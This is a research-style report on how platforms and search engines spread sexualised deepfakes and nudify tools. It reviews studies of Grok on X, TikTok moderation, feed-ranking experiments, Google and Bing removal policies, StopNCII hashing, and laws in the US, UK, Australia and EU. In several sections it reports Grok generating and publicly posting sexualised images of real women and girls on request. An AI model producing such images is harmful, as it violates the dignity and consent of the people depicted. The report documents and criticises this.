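We can learn more about ranking from TikTok's responses to Maldita's complaints than from the likes. Maldita reported 15 accounts and 60 videos. TikTok found no violation in 14 of the accounts and restricted the other. It removed or restricted 14 of the videos, then four more after an appeal, and left 42 untouched. Maldita says TikTok answered each appeal exactly 30 minutes later, which suggests that no person reviewed it. If a platform's harm scores depend on the same judgement as its moderation, the 42 videos would score near zero, and the feed would rank them on predicted engagement alone.

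Research on how feeds handle other subjects has found a stronger link between engagement and exposure. Amnesty International's *Dragged into the rabbit hole* reports that TikTok's feed led children who engaged with mental health content into a cycle of depressive, self-harm and suicide content. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for sexualised deepfakes, in which researchers use an account to linger on one and count how many more the feed shows.

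### Grok images and mentions of tools on X

Grok posts the pictures it makes on X as replies that other users can see, so making a picture also publishes it. X holds the records of both creation and publication, so it should be the easiest place to measure how abuse material spreads, but the published studies measure only how much users made.

The first estimates covered the nine days when the problem was at its worst, around the start of 2026. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women, 41% of its image posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center used AI to classify a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images, found 12,995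 (65%) to be sexualised, and applied that share to the full set. Sampling error is less than one percentage point either way with a sample that large, so the gap between the two estimates must come mostly from what each counted and how its software judged the pictures.

Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* noted that a sizeable part of the visible activity came from adult content creators who asked Grok to undress their own photos to benefit from the surge of attention. The estimates above do not separate these consensual images from abuse.

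AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) collected 20,000 Grok images and 50,000 requests between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else's post. A fake posted in reply to a woman's own photograph reaches her followers, her colleagues and anyone else who opens the thread, even if the recommender system doesn't promote it. AI Forensics later reported that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January, after X announced restrictions.

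*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) is the most careful study of the period after those restrictions. Between 19 February and 27 March, the researchers used ten accounts to visit Grok's public page of replies at random times, collecting about 20 recent conversations on each visit. Of the 2 million conversations they collected, 51,477 contained an image that Grok had made, and they could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. One of the researchers checked them all and confirmed 1,526.

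That is 3.05% of the conversations with images, or 2.94% without the 57 confirmed cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Some of the 1,436 conversations with missing images may have been abusive ones that X or the user had deleted. Even if all 1,436 were abusive, the share would rise only to 5.8%.

The fall from 65% to 3% does not measure the effect of X's restrictions, because the first figure counts every sexualised picture and the second counts only those where a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person. Fontana and colleagues collected no data from before the restrictions and draw no conclusion about a trend. The drop AI Forensics found, from 53% to under 10%, is better evidence of a trend because it compares similar figures two weeks apart. Fontana and colleagues do show that the abuse continued throughout the five weeks they studied,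 after X had limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 people. The 170 who had made at least two requests that Grok fulfilled accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. X could therefore have prevented a fifth of the abuse in this sample by stopping nine accounts. About four fifths of the targets appeared to be women or girls. The AI model classified nearly a quarter as private individuals, but a check found that it classified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time.

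Fontana and colleagues report no views, likes or reposts, and they say they did not measure resharing. Their sample counts an image seen by ten people the same as one seen by ten million, so it can be used to estimate how often Grok produces abuse but not how often people encounter it. The 3% of images that are abusive could account for very different shares of views. Suppose the other 97 in every 100 get 100 views each. If the three abusive images get 1,000 views each, they account for 24% of all views. If they get ten views each, they account for 0.3%.

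Counts of advertising on X have the same limitation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) searched seven platforms, along with forums, blogs and review sites, for mentions of 31 nudify tools between June 2020 and July 2025. It found 410,592 mentions, 70% of them (289,660) on X. In one month, 29,126 posts on X mentioned roughly four tools, and in another, 16,414 advertised a single tool. ISD suspected automation because the usernames followed uniform patterns and accounts reposted the material in bulk.

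A count of mentions doesn't measure how many users X sends to the tools, so it cannot establish ISD's claim that X is a major driver of users to them. Automated accounts with no followers can publish 29,000 posts that hardly anyone reads. The 70% share may also reflect the limits of the monitoring software, which covered only public pages on Facebook and Instagram. Not every mention is an advert. A spike on Tumblr in early 2023 came from a post that criticised the tools after a woman described her experience as a victim.

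Criticism of a nudify tool can send people looking for it. ISD found that requests on the message board 4chan for fakes made with one early app peaked at 4,705 mentions in the week after a news article exposed the app in June 2019. Google searches for another app rose in August 2021 after a British member of parliament called for a ban. A feed that promotes a news story about a nudify tool may therefore increase demand, even though the story contains no abuse material and a harm penalty would not apply to it.

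Outside researchers have tried to find out what X recommends. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data in late 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a right to request public platform data, and X refused. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, tried to study sexualised AI images on the platform. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's research and that the problem goes far beyond Grok. The European Commission is investigating X's recommender systems as well as Grok and, unlike researchers, has powers to demand data.

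### An experiment on engagement ranking

Nobody has measured how feeds treat synthetic abuse material, so the best evidence about the mechanism comes from other content. The most directly relevant experiment is in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension recorded the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers separately retrieved the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

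This design controls for which accounts people follow. It also separates what people react to from what they say they want, because Twitter's ranking predicted reactions, such as replying to a post or spending two minutes on it, while the survey asked for a considered opinion.

The ranked posts expressed more anger than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations (the typical spread of the scores), and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Participants rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated the ranked political posts lower than the newest political posts, by 0.18.

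The general mechanism plausibly carries over to sexual deepfakes, since they can draw replies and shares even from people they disgust. Twitter's system was similar to the weighted sums of predictions that other platforms use. A 2026 audit by Morosini and colleagues, which used accounts run by AI agents, also found that X's ranked feed amplified toxic posts overall, so the pattern continued after Twitter became X.

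The size of the effect does not apply to abuse material. Platforms ban much of this material and score nudity separately, so a filter that does not affect an angry political post may still demote or remove a deepfake that attracts reactions. The experiment also excluded adverts, one of the main ways nudify tools reach people.

If the experiment were repeated to look for abuse material, it would probably find too little to measure. The 806 users supplied about 8,000 posts from each timeline. If one post in 10,000 contained synthetic abuse material, the researchers would expect to find fewer than one. Detecting a doubling, from one in 10,000 to two, would take roughly 235,000 posts from each timeline, or the first ten posts of some 23,500 users. The chronological baseline includes only accounts that the user follows, and most people follow nobody who posts deepfakes. Their baseline is therefore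 zero, and a single recommended item makes the ratio infinite. An auditor would have to report the difference between the timelines in items per 10,000 posts instead of the ratio.

Milli and colleagues also tested a remedy, rebuilding each user's timeline from the ten posts the user said they most wanted to see. The new timeline contained less anger and hostility, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from posts that attacked the user's own political side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Asking viewers what they want protects viewers but does little for the people the posts attack. The same applies to people depicted in deepfakes, because a feed that perfectly satisfied its users would still show deepfakes to those who enjoy them.

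A small change to the rule worked better. When a user rated several posts equally, Milli and colleagues broke the tie in favour of posts without hostility to opponents, which greatly reduced the amplification of hostile posts. In Phillips-Brown's terms, concern for the target supplemented relevance without overriding it. Ties are far more common in a feed than in a search for a named tool, so platforms could remove a lot of abuse material from feeds with little loss to their users, if their classifiers can recognise it.

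### What people post and what platforms recommend

Some studies count what people posted, and others record what a platform selected to show. The table gives each study's type and whether it has a baseline, such as a chronological feed or a comparable group of posts.

| Study | Is it about synthetic abuse material or nudify tools? | Counts posts | Records what the platform offered | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
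| Tech Transparency Project | Yes, tools | No | Yes, suggestions and adverts | None |
| Global Witness, in the BBC report | No, pornography in general | No | Yes, suggestions to new accounts | None |
| Stanusch and colleagues | Partly, some childlike figures | Yes | Only to find accounts | Other AI accounts, for views |
| Maldita, in Duffy | Yes, sexualised AI-generated girls | Yes | No | None |
| Fontana and colleagues | Yes, images | Yes | No | None |
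| ISD | Yes, mentions of tools | Yes | No | None |
| Milli and colleagues | No, mostly political and emotional content | No | Yes, ranked feed | Chronological feed |

No study in the table compares how often a feed recommends synthetic abuse material with how often people would see it under a stated baseline, and none appears to exist elsewhere. It is plausible that feeds amplify sexual deepfakes, but this is unproven. App stores have been proven to suggest and advertise nudify tools, at least in the case of Apple's suggestions and both companies' adverts, although nobody outside the companies knows how many people followed those suggestions and adverts.

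Platforms could use their own logs to settle whether their recommendation feeds favour abuse material. For each item it removes as abuse, a company can count how many views came from the feed and how many from searches, shared links and the poster's own page. If 80% of the views of removed deepfakes came from the feed, against 60% for ordinary posts of similar age, the feed would be favouring the deepfakes. The company could publish the two percentages without exposing any victim or requiring outside researchers to look at the images. The figures would still omit material that moderators had wrongly allowed, such as the 42 videos that TikTok left up after Maldita reported them.

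## What companies and laws require search engines to remove

Google and Microsoft publish rules for removing abuse material from their search results, and several governments have added legal duties. These rules work best when an image shows a particular person who knows it exists and reports it. They do much less about sites that specialise in abuse, and least about nudify tools.

### A removal request to Google

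A woman who finds a sexual image of herself in Google's image results can ask Google to remove it. She clicks the three dots on the image, chooses to remove the result and selects the reason that it is a sexual image of her. Wong (2026) announced this option in February in *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search*. She must sign in to a Google account to use it. The form lets her report several images at once and specify whether the picture is real or AI-generated, and she can follow her requests on one page.

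To report a web page, she fills in a form with its address, and Google reviews only the addresses she submits. A fake qualifies if she is identifiable in it, it falsely shows her nude or in a sexually explicit situation, and someone distributed it without her consent. Google also accepts requests about pages that tie a person's name or photograph to pornography for no apparent reason, even if the pages contain no sexual image of that person. This category fits the spam that Dismislab found on university sites, and probably the gateway pages that put a politician's portrait beside a nudify tool. However, removing one politician's gateway page does not remove her colleagues' pages, so each of them has to find and report her own.

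Google aims to review each request within 48 hours and emails the result. It may refuse if it considers the content newsworthy. A full removal takes the page's address out of all results, while a partial removal hides it only from searches that include the person's name or another identifier. After a partial removal, the page can still appear in general searches for deepfakes.

When Google removes an image, its systems also look for copies and remove those, unless the person who reported it opts out. Google's vice president for government affairs, Isakowitz (2024), told US senators that the company's own hashing technology catches duplicates of the vast majority of the intimate images Google removes after a report. He conceded that people can alter an image to evade the match, and the victim may then have to report it again.

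Google can also filter explicit results from searches similar to the one in the request. Higham (2024) wrote in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search* that this filtering follows any successful request about a fake. According to Isakowitz's letter three months later and Wong's announcement, the person has to ask for it. An adult performer who reports a deepfake may have good reason to decline, because she may not want her own films to disappear from searches for her name. But most victims would probably be safer if the filter were on by default, because someone filling in the form in distress can easily miss an option.

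Finally, when Google removes many pages from a site, it also demotes the site's other pages, because Higham wrote that such a site is probably not high-quality. *Improving Search to better protect people from harassment* explains that Google had earlier applied the same method to sites that make people pay to have content about them removed. Google has not said how many removals trigger a demotion. In June 2025 it changed its description of the trigger from a "high" to a "significant" volume, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Removal-Based Demotion Systems Changes Threshold* (2025).

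### Bing and hash matching

Microsoft has a similar process for Bing, described in *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024). The person submits the addresses of the image and of the page that contains it, and confirms that someone shared it without consent. If Microsoft's reviewers agree, the company removes the links from Bing worldwide. Anyone under 18 uses a separate route for reporting child sexual exploitation.

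In the same announcement, Microsoft acknowledged concerns that reports from users might not be enough, and said it was testing hash matching with StopNCII, a service run by SWGfL. It works as follows:

1. An adult selects an intimate image, real or synthetic, on her own phone or computer.
2. Software on the device calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, and the image never leaves the device.
3. StopNCII shares the hash with the companies that take part.
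4. Each company compares it with the hashes of images on its own service.
5. If a match breaks the company's rules, the company removes the image.

An exact hash changes when a single bit of the file changes, so resizing a picture prevents a match. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which StopNCII uses, can still match a picture after small changes, but not after extensive ones.

The company receives only a fingerprint, or hash, of the image, so it cannot check what the image shows until it finds a match. Someone could submit the hash of an embarrassing news photograph. Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026) refers to "validated" hashes, human review of reported cases and a route for appeals, which should reduce that risk. With this announcement, Microsoft extended the matching from Bing to OneDrive, Xbox and the free version of Teams.

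By the end of August 2024, the Bing test had led to action on 268,899 images. In all of 2025, people sent Microsoft 1,086 removal requests. These figures cover different periods and count different things, since one request can list several images and one hash can match many copies. Still, the gap of about 250 to 1 suggests that scanning removes far more images than individual reports do.

Hash matching has a serious gap for deepfakes. It can't help a woman with a fake she has never seen, because she can make a hash only of a picture she has. Microsoft describes the matching as working on image search, so an ordinary text link to the page hosting the picture could remain.

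Bing was the first search engine to partner with StopNCII, according to SWGfL's *Microsoft Bing Becomes First Search Engine to Partner with StopNCII.org*. Google was still in talks with StopNCII when Isakowitz wrote to the senators in October 2024. The following September, Hunt (2025) announced in *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search* that Google would start using StopNCII's hashes "over the next few months".

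### What the companies publish about removals

Microsoft acted on two thirds of the requests it received in 2025 (723 of 1,086), according to its *Digital Safety Content Report*. The figures combine Bing with file-storage services such as OneDrive, so they do not show how many links Bing removed. The report also gives no count of StopNCII matches, so the public cannot tell whether the 268,899 matches in 2024 were typical.

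Microsoft publishes far more about child sexual abuse material than about adult cases. In 2025 it acted on 645,118 items of child sexual abuse material in Bing, and found 99.38% of them itself, through PhotoDNA scanning and other checks. In adult cases, a victim must first report the image or create a hash of it.

EU law requires Microsoft to publish a separate report, but it adds little about search results. The *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* lists 31 orders from EU governments in the first half of 2026, two of which, both from France, concerned adult sexual material. The orders cover content from "recipients of the service", a term that Microsoft notes does not include the owners of indexed websites.

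Google gives no figure for removals from Search in its announcements or on its help pages for victims. Isakowitz gave the senators figures for YouTube and Google's app store, but none for Search. He said that 9 to 11 of every 10,000 YouTube views in the second quarter of 2024 were of videos that broke the rules, and that the app store had blocked 2.28 million apps in 2023. Higham's only figure was the claimed fall of over 70% in exposure on certain searches. Nobody outside the company can say how well the process works without knowing how many requests Google receives, what share it refuses and how long it takes.

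### Rules for whole sites and for tools

The companies treat images, whole sites and tools differently.

| Target | Google Search | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate image of an adult | Removes it on request, looks for copies, and announced StopNCII matching in 2025 | Removes it worldwide on request and uses StopNCII matching |
| Site that specialises in such images | Demotes it after a "significant" volume of removals | Demotes it after repeated reports |
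| Nudify tool's own site | Its removal rules do not mention tools | Demotes sites marketed as tools for making deepfake pornography |
| Child sexual abuse material | Blocks results that lead to it | Removes pages identified by child protection bodies or by PhotoDNA |

In an April 2025 letter to a UK parliamentary committee, Microsoft (2025) said that it lowers the ranking of sites with repeated reports, which it marks as "low authority", and of sites marketed as tools for creating deepfake pornography. The second rule does not depend on victims' reports. It may explain why the harmful results that Digitalt Ansvar had counted on Bing in 2024 were gone by October 2025. A month later, however, Internet Matters still found many nudify sites when it searched Bing for one phrase.

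Only the person shown in an adult image, or her representative, can ask Google to remove it, so a nudify tool's site rarely collects enough removals to trigger the demotion signal. Google had begun to demote such tools by 2024, but the Internet Matters test still found many on its first page of results. Google's app store already has a rule that would suit search. According to Isakowitz, it bans apps that claim to undress people, even those sold as pranks. Google has enforced the ban poorly, but the ban shows that it can define the category.

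Both companies' signals for whole sites also depend on how many victims come forward. Microsoft granted 723 requests in 2025. If all of them had concerned Bing and had been spread evenly over the 160 sites that Shultz searched in July 2026, there would have been four or five per site. A request may cover several pages, so the signal could be somewhat stronger, but it would still be weak for all but the most notorious sites.

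Google holds the features it adds to the results page to a stricter standard than the links. It bans explicit material and unwanted sexualisation of a person from information panels, carousels and search predictions, partly because people may take a feature's presentation as a sign of quality. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to AI answers written in confident prose. In early 2024, before Google's AI Overview launched, the policies did not list AI answers among the features they covered.

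Microsoft applies classifiers to the prompts people type into Bing's AI search. When a classifier flags a prompt, Bing may withhold the generated answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search. If Bing sent someone looking for a nudify tool to ordinary search, the usual ranking rules would determine the results.

### Delisting against demotion

Digitalt Ansvar argues that search engines should, by default, delist sites and pages that openly advertise sexual deepfakes made without consent or tools for making them. Where delisting is not technically or legally possible, it wants search engines to demote these results steeply, with warnings if needed. Its main argument for delisting over demotion is that anyone willing to keep looking can still find a demoted site.

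Shultz and colleagues propose, more narrowly, that search engines automatically delist every page of a domain that the authorities have seized. They object that the right to erasure under EU data protection law works for only one web address and one person at a time. The sites that Manhattan prosecutors seized showed about 1,200 people. Under a page-by-page system, each of them would have had to find and report the images, whereas delisting 12 domains would have covered everyone.

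Delisting is much harder to defend for sites that mix abusive and legitimate pages. Digitalt Ansvar found three kinds of harmful result on Google: tools, dedicated deepfake sites, and individual videos on large pornography sites that do not specialise in fakes. The removal threshold derived earlier shows why these need different treatment. Suppose again that wrongly including an abusive page does nine times as much harm as wrongly removing a legitimate one, and call the harm from one wrong removal B. Delisting a site with 10,000 pages, 9,000 of them abusive, causes 1,000B of harm and prevents 81,000B. Delisting a pornography site of the same size with 100 abusive pages causes 9,900B of harm and prevents only 900B. Delisting causes as much harm as it prevents when a tenth of a site's pages are abusive.

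A company can rarely measure that share because, as Microsoft told the committee, non-consensual images may look like other adult content. Higham said that telling an actor's consensual nude scenes from deepfakes of the same actor is a technical challenge. A site's marketing is better evidence, and Digitalt Ansvar relies on it, but the site's owner can rewrite a description in minutes. Digitalt Ansvar also asks the Danish government to set up a working group on consent online.

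The companies also cite access to information as a reason to limit removals. In *How Bing delivers search results*, Microsoft says that it removes results only in a narrow set of circumstances and gives people relevant results when they clearly want something specific, even if the source is less credible. This is a reasonable default for a search engine, but it is a weak defence of nudify tools, as is the appeal to the searcher's autonomy.

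Wrongful delisting can also be easier to contest than wrongful demotion. Bing tries to put a notice at the bottom of the page when it has removed results, and the owner of a delisted site can appeal. The owner of a demoted site, such as the price-comparison site Foundem, may see only a fall in traffic. Demotion is milder for people searching, but it can harm the owner nearly as much as delisting.

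Bing already delists sites based on the judgments of outside expert bodies. It removes pages that the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and similar bodies in the United States and Germany have identified as hosting or giving access to child sexual abuse material. In the United States, it also blocks online pharmacies named on the Food and Drug Administration's list of warning letters.

Sites that specialise in sexual deepfakes of adults could have a similar list. Seized domains would be the easiest to include, because the authorities have already acted and nothing lawful remains to find. MLex's *US FTC warns companies about compliance with TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. Bing could in principle block those companies as it blocks the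 pharmacies. The cases differ, however, because the letters were about the duty to remove images on request and did not declare the tools illegal.

Microsoft may accept such an arrangement. When the UK committee proposed a new commission that could obtain court orders, Microsoft replied that such procedures, subject to due process and human rights, can help deal with illegal content quickly, "including in search services". An independent decision would answer much of the objection about wrongful removal. Search engines could then remove the listed sites from results, demote suspicious unlisted sites, and remove individual pages from mixed sites.

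### The attorneys general's letter

American state officials have pressed search engines for stronger action without claiming the power to require it. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to the legal heads of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, asking the companies to describe how they restrict sexual deepfakes and the tools for making them, and to commit to doing more (State Attorneys General, 2025). They said they respected the companies' First Amendment right to free speech, and they cited no law that search engines were breaking.

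The attorneys general argued mainly by comparing search results. They found that searches about building a bomb generally led to government pages, encyclopaedias and responsible scientific articles, and that searches about methods of suicide brought up helplines and treatment options. But searches for sexual deepfakes or nudify tools brought up the tools, lists ranking the best of them and links to the images, with no warning beyond an occasional blurred thumbnail. The attorneys general concluded that search companies can protect people even from results they are seeking, and had not done so for these searches.

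The suicide comparison is stronger than the bomb comparison. Microsoft says it shows prevention resources when a query suggests suicidal intent and treats pages that promote methods as low authority. Both are deliberate choices that it could extend to other subjects. The bomb results are weaker evidence of a choice, because governments and scientists have written a great deal about explosives, and ordinary ranking may put their pages first without any special rule. Fewer authoritative pages compete with those for nudify tools.

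A suicidal person is in danger and may accept help from a helpline, but someone looking for a nudify tool endangers another person, so a notice has to persuade the searcher to stop. Google's redesigned notice for child abuse searches shows that wording can make a modest difference.

Google and Microsoft had already described some of their measures to legislators in the letters of October 2024 and April 2025. Less than four weeks after the attorneys general wrote, Google announced that it would use StopNCII's hashes. Hunt attributed the change to survivors and advocates and did not mention the attorneys general's letter. Hash matching does not address tools or lists of tools, which were the subject of much of that letter.

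### The US TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which became law in May 2025, requires a "covered platform" to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty has applied since 19 May 2026, and the FTC enforces it (FTC, 2026). Civil penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*.

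Web search probably falls outside this duty. Willkie's *Congress Passes TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) quotes the definition of a covered platform, which covers two kinds of service. The first "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content", which does not describe a search engine. The second is a service whose regular business is to "publish, curate, host, or make available" non-consensual intimate images. This reads more naturally as aimed at sites devoted to such images, which are a tiny part of what a search engine lists, though someone could argue that a search engine makes them available every day.

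The removal duty also concerns images "published on the covered platform", whereas a search engine mostly links to images on other people's sites. Image search is less clear because the engine displays small copies of the pictures on its own pages. The FTC's examples of covered services include social media, messaging, image or video sharing, and gaming, but not search. The FTC sent compliance letters to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and to Microsoft, but Alphabet also owns YouTube and Microsoft runs Xbox, so the letters do not settle whether the duty applies to search.

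The Act can still affect search indirectly. If a host deletes an image, the search result leads nowhere and should disappear after the crawler's next visit. The Act also seems to have influenced the companies' rules. Microsoft cited the Act when announcing its changes in May 2026, and Google's 48-hour target for reviewing requests matches the legal deadline for removal.

Critics expect the Act to lead platforms to remove lawful speech. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's text gives some grounds for this concern. A removal request needs only a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable if the image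 turns out to be lawful.

The penalty can give platforms a reason to delete images that are probably lawful. Suppose that wrongly deleting a lawful image costs a platform $50 in lost goodwill, while ignoring a valid request costs the full $53,088. The platform then saves money by deleting any image with more than about a 0.1% chance of being abusive. Most platforms will not expect the full penalty every time, but the threshold would still be only 1% if the expected penalty were about $5,000.

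Extending the duty to search engines would make this problem worse in one respect. A host may know who uploaded a picture and can ask about consent, but a search engine usually has no relationship with the uploader. Wrongly removing an image from search results would do less damage than wrongly deleting it, though, because the image would stay online.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services to use proportionate systems to minimise the risk that people encounter priority illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent, including fakes. Because the duty is to have adequate systems, a single bad result does not prove a breach. Microsoft told the parliamentary committee that Bing was making changes to comply. In May 2026 it said it was following an announcement by Ofcom, which enforces the Act, that companies would have to take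 new measures against intimate image abuse.

Britain has also adopted a 48-hour removal rule, according to Shultz and colleagues. They mention it only briefly, alongside the American one, and do not make clear whether it binds search engines as well as the sites that host the images. Whether it covers search engines matters most for sites based abroad that ignore British law, because delisting may be the only step a regulator can enforce.

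Australia's first industry code for search engines took effect in March 2024. It requires companies to reduce the risk that results contain material such as child sexual abuse imagery, and to prevent their search engines' AI features from generating synthetic versions of it. Later rules added the strict default filter for signed-in users whom the company judges likely to be under 18. The Australian rules therefore protect children, both those shown in images and those searching, more than they protect adults whose faces appear in deepfakes.

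### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google and Bing both qualify, with Bing reporting about 172 million. A smaller engine that takes its results from Bing does not have these duties itself.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks their services create. Tech Policy Press' *How Pornographic Platforms Address Gender-Based Violence* points out that intimate image abuse spans several of the law's risk categories, and that critics find some of them vague. Shultz and colleagues note that the article names gender-based violence and effects on civic discourse, so it clearly covers deepfakes of women politicians.

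Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks, with particular attention to fundamental rights. Suggested measures include changing a ranking system. Neither article orders a search engine to delist a particular page or type of site, and EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal.

Digitalt Ansvar doubts that Google's demotion of deepfake sites is "effective" in this sense. It compares the risk a search engine would pose without any measures with the risk that remains after them, and concludes that Google has left the material too easy to find. Google could answer that measures must also be proportionate, and that demotion protects lawful sites from mistakes. That is a good argument for mixed sites but a poor one for sites that advertise abuse by name. In 2024, Digitalt Ansvar complained to the Danish regulator, which passed the complaint to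 its Irish counterpart, but only the European Commission can enforce Articles 34 and 35 against the largest search engines.

Regulators could make the standard more specific without new legislation. The Commission and a board of national regulators publish a yearly report on systemic risks and good practice, and Digitalt Ansvar wants it to name delisting as best practice. The second edition, the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), covers gender-based violence.

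EU data protection law gives individuals a more direct claim. Under the "right to be forgotten", a person can ask a search engine to delist pages from searches for her name. Google says it delists pages on this basis but often refuses requests that have no clear basis in law. Shultz and colleagues argue that a sexual deepfake of an identifiable politician plainly breaches data protection law, but that enforcement is weak because it mostly depends on a victim noticing and complaining. Even after a successful request, the page can still appear in searches that don't use her name.

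The EU's new ban on nudification systems followed the Grok scandal. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how the scandal also led to investigations of X under the Digital Services Act and data protection law, and to calls for further safeguards. The ban applies to AI systems that generate the images, so it does not appear to require search engines to delist nudify sites. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway pages too, which are one step closer to the tools than search results are.

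The ban may still affect search through the Digital Services Act, whose definition of illegal content includes information about unlawful products and services. Now that supplying a nudify tool is illegal in the EU, a page that sells one is easier to class as illegal content, and Google and Microsoft must assess and reduce the risk of it spreading through search. They would find it harder to justify a first page of results full of such tools than in late 2025, when audits found them.

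The ban applies directly to search products that generate images. Bing includes an image generator, so Microsoft needs adequate safeguards there against sexualised images of real people, regardless of Bing's rules for ranking links to other companies' tools.

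## What visitor traffic shows about search and demotion

Search engines demote deepfake sites so that fewer people reach them, but neither Google nor Microsoft publishes how many searchers click through to such sites. Outsiders rely on estimates, mostly from Similarweb, which sells website traffic data. These estimates show that search is a large source of visitors to abuse sites, but they are much weaker evidence of how many visitors Google's demotion has kept away.

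### How outsiders estimate a site's traffic

Similarweb uses statistical models to estimate each site's traffic, including how visitors arrived. The models combine visitor counts that millions of websites and apps share with the company, browsing records from devices that run its consumer products, records from partners such as internet providers, and public information that its software collects from web pages.

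Owners of deepfake sites have little reason to share visitor counts, so traffic estimates presumably depend on the sampled devices. If the sample catches one visit in every 1,000 (an invented figure), a site with 4 million monthly visits produces 4,000 sightings, and chance typically shifts the estimate by about 1.6%. With 5,000 monthly visits, a site produces about five sightings, and the typical shift is 45%. A site with 375 monthly visits produces no sightings in about two months out of three.

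Similarweb's platform does not show visit counts for sites with fewer than 5,000 visits. Customers can still get these counts through a data feed, and Similarweb's *Why does the API return exact values for small sites?* describes them as suitable for adding up over several months or sites. The smallest tool in ISD's 2025 study had an estimated 375 visits in a month, which is best read as very few.

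Estimates for larger sites are better but still rough. In *Measuring user interactions with websites*, Jansen, Jung and Salminen (2022) compared Similarweb with Google Analytics, which counts visits through code on the site itself. Across 86 websites, Similarweb's averages were 19.4% lower for visits and 38.7% lower for unique visitors, though the two services ranked the sites in a similar order. In *Which 3rd-Party Traffic Estimate Best Matches Google Analytics?* (2022), the marketing software company SparkToro tested four services on 641 sites whose owners had volunteered their data. Similarweb came within 30% of Google Analytics about 63% of the time for larger sites, but it did worst of the four for sites with under 5,000 monthly users.

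Neither test was designed around abuse sites, whose visitors probably do more to hide their activity. But a constant error matters less for comparisons over time. If Similarweb undercounts a site's traffic by 20% both before and after a ranking change, the percentage fall in traffic is still correct.

### How many people visit, and how they arrive

Similarweb estimated that search engines supplied between 43% and 83% of visits in September 2025 to the abuse sites that Digitalt Ansvar found in its audit that year. Digitalt Ansvar concluded that search supplies most of these sites' traffic, but that is not true of the site at 43%. It also chose the sites from Google search results, which favours sites that do well in search, so the figures may overstate how much abuse sites in general rely on search.

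The largest deepfake site, which has since closed, got 60% of its traffic from unpaid search results in June 2024, according to Indicator's *Faked Up 12*. By comparison, search supplied 14.6% of visits to the 1,000 most popular websites in September 2026, according to calculations from Similarweb's figures in locaihost data's *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits from AI* (2026). The second figure is a low benchmark because people go straight to famous sites, and small sites of every kind probably depend more on search.

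Nudify tools seem to depend less on search than sites that publish deepfakes do. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) breaks down 161 million visits to the ten most visited tool sites between December 2025 and February 2026.

| How visitors arrived | Visits (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, such as by typing the address | 84.5 | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 | 25.0% |
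| Links on other websites | 26.0 | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 | 3.6% |
| Display adverts | 4.4 | 2.7% |
| Paid search results | 0.001 | Under 0.001% |

The 25% figure probably understates how often people first find a tool through search. ISD found articles promoting the tools among the top results on Google, Bing and Yahoo. A person who searches, opens such an article and then clicks through to a tool counts as a visitor from another website. If every visit from another website began with a search, search's share would be 41%. Repeat visits can also lower search's share. Someone who finds a tool through Google and returns nine times by bookmark adds one search visit and nine direct ones.

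Other searches come from people who already know the site. When they type its name into Google instead of the address bar, the visit counts as search traffic, and demoting the site for general queries would not prevent it. No published figure separates these visits from other search traffic.

Social media sent far fewer visitors than search. X sent 1.3 million visits to the ten sites, or 0.8%, and YouTube sent 1.8 million. That weakens ISD's earlier description of X as a major driver of users, which was based on counts of mentions, though some clicks on links in apps may be counted as direct visits. Paid search sent only 1,406 visits in three months. Indicator had seen 15 different adverts in Google searches for such tools in about a week in the summer of 2024, so Google may since have blocked these adverts, at least for the biggest sites.

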